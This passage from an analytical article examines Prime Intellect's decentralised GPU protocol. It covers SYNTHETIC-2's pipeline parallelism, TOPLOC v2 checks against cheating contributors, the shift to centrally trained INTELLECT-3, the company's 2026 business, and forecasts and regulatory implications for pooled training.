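Gaming PCs probably played no part. The April announcement said that four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough, but the machine in the contributors' guide has four A100s, which are data-centre chips. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), a summary of an interview with Weisser, mentions only A100s and H100s, and says that gaming cards would be able to join the next run. It puts the cost of computing at roughly $100,000, but this is only a rough guide because the summary is an informal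 source.

### SYNTHETIC-2: one model on several machines

The next run began on 23 June and again produced reasoning traces. Prime Intellect lists 465,000 tasks in its base set, and the network generated four million traces for them. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote model answers to the harder tasks. Three smaller models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, also attempted the tasks that a program could grade, and the company used their success rates to label each task's difficulty for later reinforcement learning.

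SYNTHETIC-2 was meant to let small machines run large models together through pipeline parallelism. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the protocol can assign the first layers to one machine, the following layers to a second, and so on. Each machine passes its intermediate result to the next. The last machine selects the next token and sends it back to the first to begin another cycle.

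This saves memory but adds a network delay at every handover. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), published in April as a preview of the software, derives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ *B* / (*N* × *L*)

Here *B* is the number of answers the group generates at the same time, *N* the number of machines and *L* the delay per handover. A typical delay between continents is 0.1 seconds. At that delay, two machines generating a single answer can produce at most 5 tokens per second, however fast their chips are, so 5,000 tokens take almost 17 minutes. Generating 100 answers at once raises the limit to 500 tokens per second in total. Splitting the model makes room for more simultaneous answers because it leaves each machine more memory for them. But the company calculates that longer chains increase total output only if the computation for each token takes longer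 than one handover, which is rarely true over the public internet.

Short chains of neighbouring machines are therefore best. The orchestrator grouped machines by memory and location, dissolved a group when a member failed, and merged machines into better groups when it could. Prime Intellect's *Grouping for Smaller GPUs in SYNTHETIC-2* warned owners of small GPUs that they might have to wait until enough similar machines had joined.

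It is unclear how much of the work these groups did. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so storing them at one byte each would take at least 28 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Splitting the model across seven machines with four cards each would take at least 0.7 seconds per token at intercontinental delays. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes only two arrangements for R1, a single server with eight H200s and a pair of servers with eight A100s or H100s each. The sample configuration in the same post allows only the single server, which doesn't need to split the model across the internet. Gaming cards probably worked mostly on the smaller models. The post gives no count of traces from groups of machines, so the run shows that Prime Intellect built the grouping software but gives little evidence of how well it performed.

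### Who supplied the GPUs

Prime Intellect counted 1,253 GPUs, and says that more than 1,250 joined within three days. That is far more than INTELLECT-2's 18 named contributors, although one figure counts GPUs and the other counts contributors. The total includes 49 servers with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each. These 736 GPUs are 59 per cent of the total, and are much more powerful than the "numerous" 3090s and 4090s that the company also mentions. If the other 517 GPUs were all gaming cards with 24 gigabytes, the data-centre chips had about 87 per cent of the memory.

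Some of these servers may have come from Prime Intellect's own marketplace. Contributors could connect their own hardware or choose a "fully managed" option, in which they rented GPUs from the company and donated the computing time. According to Prime Intellect's guide, the platform then automatically selected suitable GPUs and software. These rented machines are in the data centres of cloud companies that Prime Intellect already works with, and the renter has much less opportunity to tamper with them than with hardware they own. They test whether the protocol can coordinate many servers, but they are a poor test of whether it can cope with strangers' hardware. The company did not publish how many of the 1,253 GPUs were rented this way.

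### TOPLOC v2

The original TOPLOC compares a fingerprint of the model's last layer with the validator's own calculation. Prime Intellect extended it for SYNTHETIC-2 in two ways.

When several machines each run part of a model, the validator first checks only the final result. An error in an early layer carries through to later ones, so a correct result implies that every machine did its work correctly, and the whole group is rewarded. If the result is wrong, the validator replays the work stage by stage until it finds the first faulty machine and slashes only that one, so honest members do not lose rewards for a partner's mistake.

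The other change lets a validator check how the worker picked each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software makes a weighted random choice. One way to do this is to add a random number, called Gumbel noise, to each score and take the token with the highest total. A validator with the same seed can reproduce the noise. It runs the assigned model over the finished text, adds the noise and checks whether the same tokens have the highest totals. If a smaller model wrote the text, many of its tokens will not. At least in principle, this closes the main gap in the original TOPLOC, which let a cheater generate text with a smaller model and run the assigned model over it afterwards.

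In July the company still described its paper on the method as "coming soon", so the best published evidence then was for the general idea. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested a similar check a few months later in *DiFR*. When honest machines and the verifier shared a seed, over 98 per cent of their tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens the check could almost perfectly recognise a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. It had more trouble when honest machines used different kinds of hardware, and for one of the three models it then failed to detect slightly too much randomness in the choice of tokens. This weakness matters because Prime Intellect's network accepts almost any GPU.

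Karvonen and colleagues also found that the original TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to catch small changes such as reduced precision. The fingerprints contain enough information to detect such changes, since a detector tuned to the particular model recognised 4-bit compression from very few tokens. The fixed threshold apparently misses them because it is the same for every model and so has to be loose enough for the noisiest one.

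### The 37 slashes

Prime Intellect reports that checking a result took 25 times less computation than producing it. At that rate, validators could have checked every trace using about 4 per cent of the original computation. The company also reports that TOPLOC had a "false positive rate" of 0.000925 per cent, which is 37 slashes divided by four million samples.

A false positive is honest work that a validator wrongly rejects. Taken literally, the figure means that all 37 slashes hit honest workers and that the validators caught no cheaters during the run. The company does not explain how it knew that these workers were honest. It may have counted every rejection as an error. In that case, the true false-positive rate is at most 0.000925 per cent if validators checked all four million samples, but it could be higher if they checked only some, as in INTELLECT-2.

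The number also looks larger from a contributor's point of view. A GPU owner cares about the chance of losing a reward at some point during the run, and there were 37 slashes among 1,253 GPUs, or about one for every 34. Most people would still accept that, as long as a slash cost them little.

The figure does not show how many cheats the validators missed. A low number of rejections could mean that nearly everyone was honest or that the checks were too lenient. Prime Intellect could have tested this by planting cheating workers in the network and counting how many the validators caught, but it reports no such test. As in INTELLECT-2, contributors had little to gain by cheating, since Prime Intellect told them that their computing power was "purely a donation and for testing purposes only".

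## What happened to the protocol after July 2025

When Prime Intellect released the SYNTHETIC-2 data on 10 July 2025, it announced that it planned another "distributed RL run", meaning reinforcement learning on machines around the world. It said that INTELLECT-2 had already shown that this worked, and that the next run would unlock more computing power and achieve "state-of-the-art model performance". It also said it hoped to turn a model called INTELLECT-3 into a leading coding agent, a program that writes and tests software by itself. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 in November, but had trained it on a single cluster.

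### INTELLECT-3

Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that the cluster had 512 H200 GPUs in 64 servers, and that all the training, including experiments, took two months. The servers exchanged data at 400 gigabits per second, almost 700 times as fast as INTELLECT-2's relay servers had sent out new versions of the model. If the GPUs ran the whole time, they used about 740,000 GPU-hours. At the prices Prime Intellect charged for H100s in 2024, this would have cost between $1.1 million and $3 million, compared with roughly $100,000 for INTELLECT-2.

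| | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion, of which 12 billion are active for each token |
| Starting model | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | GLM-4.5-Air base, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| Machines producing rollouts | Outside contributors' | 44 servers in the cluster |
| Machines training the model | The company's own cluster | 16 servers in the same cluster |
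| Rollouts per step | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Age of rollouts | Two steps | Up to eight steps |

INTELLECT-3 was a much better model than INTELLECT-2. It scored 88.0 per cent on AIME25 and 69.3 per cent on a version of LiveCodeBench, while Z.ai's own finished version of the same starting model scored 82.0 and 61.5. The two INTELLECT runs also differed in their starting models, data and size, so the improvement doesn't show that central training produces better models.

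INTELLECT-3's coding problems came largely from SYNTHETIC-2, and it again used asynchronous reinforcement learning, which Prime Intellect now considered the only practical way to train agents efficiently at scale. However, the training software that Senghaas and colleagues describe lacks the parts of the protocol that dealt with untrusted contributors, including the ledger, the invitations, and the validators that checked rollouts with TOPLOC.

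Prime Intellect gave no reason for the change in either the technical report or its release post, *INTELLECT-3*. The plans at the end of both texts cover further training, more varied tasks and agents that work for longer, but not another distributed run.

Slow connections alone are probably not a sufficient explanation. At two bytes per parameter, INTELLECT-3 takes up 212 gigabytes, and INTELLECT-2's relay servers would have needed about 48 minutes to send it out. A training step took 25 minutes, so workers would have been at least two steps behind, well within the eight-step delay that the company allowed.

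Memory would have been a bigger obstacle for small contributors. Four RTX 3090s, the example the company gave for INTELLECT-2, have a total of 96 gigabytes, less than half of what INTELLECT-3 needs. Owners of such machines would have had to split the model between several of them over the internet, so the pool would have consisted mainly of data-centre servers. INTELLECT-3's training also involved tools such as web search. A dishonest worker could invent search results, and TOPLOC would not detect this because it checks only the model's calculations.

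The simplest explanation may be commercial. Prime Intellect wrote in the release post that it had trained INTELLECT-3 with the same software and infrastructure it was offering on its platform, and that it would soon sell hosted training. A run on a fast cluster was a good advertisement for that service, whereas few paying customers were likely to want training on volunteers' machines.

### The code and the changed descriptions

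Prime Intellect publishes its code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. In early November 2025, its page there listed the protocol as last updated on 23 July and the protocol's smart contracts on 6 July. By 15 November, the date for the protocol had changed to 9 November, while the date for the contracts was the same. The page does not show what changed in the protocol, which could have been anything from a new feature to a corrected typo.

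By 10 March 2026, the protocol was no longer among the ten most recently updated projects on Prime Intellect's page. The oldest of the ten was last updated on 16 November, so the company either had not updated the protocol since then or had stopped showing it publicly. In November, the company had featured TOPLOC and its software for training over the internet at the top of the page, but by March it no longer did.

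Prime Intellect is not known to have announced that it has ended or archived the protocol. Its announcements of INTELLECT-3 and its 2026 funding don't mention a token or a main network, the permanent version of a blockchain on which coins have real value. The company could still have such plans, but these announcements would have been natural places to mention them. A May 2026 copy of defi-kai's article still calls the protocol "currently a testnet on Base".

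The company also began to describe its training software differently. An undated copy of the software's introductory page, Ecosyste.ms' *prime-rl*, has the subtitle "Decentralized RL Training at Scale" and mentions settings for communicating with the "Prime Protocol worker". By November 2025 the subtitle on GitHub was "Async RL Training at Scale". The new subtitle more accurately describes software that companies could use on their own clusters, but it omits decentralization, the idea that set the project apart.

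The INTELLECT-2 texts differ in a similar way. In the May 2025 technical report, Prime Intellect wrote of "permissionless compute contributors" and "untrusted inference workers". A March 2026 copy of the release post contains almost the same sentences without either adjective, and in it the company describes the training software as "designed for multi-datacenter training". It is unclear whether the company removed the adjectives later or never included them. As of June 2026, the April 2025 launch post still invited people to contribute "permissionlessly".

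### The company in 2026

In July 2026 Prime Intellect raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion (Axios, 2026). Radical Ventures led the round, and the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell took part. The company reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, in its announcement, *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. In October 2024, its customers were spending at a rate of about $4 million a year. The company does not say how much of the new total comes from renting out GPUs, or how much of that it passes on to cloud providers.

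Prime Intellect's main business is now helping companies adapt open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). It made its hosted training service, Lab, generally available in May 2026. The finance company Ramp used Lab to train a 35-billion-parameter model to search spreadsheets, and Prime Intellect says the model beat Anthropic's much larger Opus at this task. Prime Intellect also sells inference and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where models can run code. In August it launched a coding agent, Prime Agent, which users had downloaded more than 300,000 times by October, according to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026).

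Prime Intellect promised contributors a share in the ownership of jointly trained models (Prime Intellect, 2024). In its 2026 funding announcement, the company offers customers "frontier models you own", trained on their own data for their own products. The second promise is much easier to keep, because a single customer pays for the model and there are no shares to calculate. The company also says in the announcement that it plans "ever-larger compute clusters", but it does not mention the protocol.

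Among Prime Intellect's current products, Liquid compute is the closest to pooling. Customers who have reserved a cluster can offer their unused GPUs to others "across the Prime network" and take them back when they need them. This resells capacity from known customers, although the phrase resembles Prime Network, the protocol's name in the code.

Some outside profiles are out of date. A July 2026 copy of Sacra's *Community-Owned AI Model Platform* still describes, in the present tense, a protocol that lets workers join decentralised runs and tracks contributions to assign ownership. The testnet's published design did not include assigning ownership.

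### Could pooled computers reach the frontier?

Other developers have continued with the idea that Prime Intellect set aside, and supporters still expect a lot from it. Jake Brukhman founded CoinFund, which co-led Prime Intellect's first funding round. He argues in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that the usual picture of a race between the United States and China overlooks a third competitor.

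In December 2025, Epoch AI reviewed over 100 papers on decentralised training. It estimated that the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. These internet-trained models included an eight-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1. But the computation used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

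Epoch AI does not think connection speed will prevent this. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods to save bandwidth. Its sites trained for 100 steps between exchanges and compressed the numbers they exchanged to 8 bits each. Epoch AI calculates that compressing them to 4 bits and sending only the most important quarter would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Since larger models also need proportionally more training data, such a run could use 64 times as much computation. Splitting a model across machines also becomes more efficient as the model grows, because doubling the width of its layers doubles the data machines must pass on but quadruples the calculation they do in between.

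The harder problem is finding enough GPUs. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data centres held less than 2 per cent of them each, so there is plenty of hardware in principle. But its owners would have to lend it. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks as yardsticks:

| Network | What it achieved | What a similar AI network could train |
|---|---|---|
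| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak | In 100 days, a model on the scale of GPT-4 |
| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of equipment | A model on the scale of the frontier in late 2025 |

From these, Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The lower figure looks too optimistic by Epoch AI's own numbers. It puts the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, at 9 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Folding@home, the most successful volunteer project, was less than three times as large at its peak. Growing Templar 30-fold would require far more computing power than Folding@home ever attracted, and probably real payment for contributors. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will catch up this decade.

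Supporters can reasonably reply that slow connections matter less in reinforcement learning. In its INTELLECT-2 release post, Prime Intellect predicted that more complex tasks would shift even more of the work to the machines that produce rollouts. INTELLECT-3 supports part of this argument. It used 60 servers for reinforcement learning, and 44 of them produced rollouts, so untrusted contributors could in principle have supplied almost three quarters of that hardware.

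But the other quarter still has to be in one place, unless the training is also distributed. At INTELLECT-3's ratio, a run with 100,000 GPUs would need a central cluster of about 27,000. Pooling rollouts would make such a run cheaper, but it would still be too large for a small group. Reinforcement learning also needs a good model to start from, and Prime Intellect got both of its starting models from large Chinese companies. A network that relies on such models can improve on the best open ones, but it depends on someone else continuing to release them.

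Other projects have trained models from scratch on distributed computers. Clark predicted in April 2025 that someone would carry out a distributed run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. INTELLECT-3 was about that size but was trained centrally. Templar came closer to fulfilling the prediction. Epoch AI found that it was training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet that December. Pluralis has split models into parts that fit on small machines and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers. This makes gaming cards more useful than they were in Prime Intellect's runs, though the models are still small.

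Gensyn, whose co-founder Ben Fielding was an early investor in Prime Intellect, has also turned to work other than pooled training. In April 2026 it launched Delphi, a market where people and AI systems trade information. Delphi had recorded "millions in test volume" on a testnet since December, but that volume doesn't show whether strangers can train large models together.

### Consequences for regulation

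Like Clark, Epoch AI points out that much AI policy relies on training staying concentrated, and it warns that regulators could struggle to adapt if that changes. It expects decentralised projects to stay behind the frontier, but not by much, and notes that rules enforced through large data centres would not cover the models these projects train.

How much a pool would weaken such rules depends on which work it distributes. If strangers only produce rollouts, as in INTELLECT-2, regulators can still hold the central company responsible and inspect its cluster, although the cluster will be smaller than the total computation suggests. If strangers also do the training, as in Templar, there may be no large cluster to inspect. Rules aimed at developers could still work if someone organises the run and releases the model, but they would be much harder to enforce against a network that nobody controls.

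Small central clusters can escape the same rules. The largest data centres have almost 600 times as many GPUs as the cluster that trained INTELLECT-3, so a regulator looking only for giant sites would have missed that run as well. Prime Intellect could train a strong model on so little hardware because Z.ai had already done the most expensive part of the training and published the resulting model.
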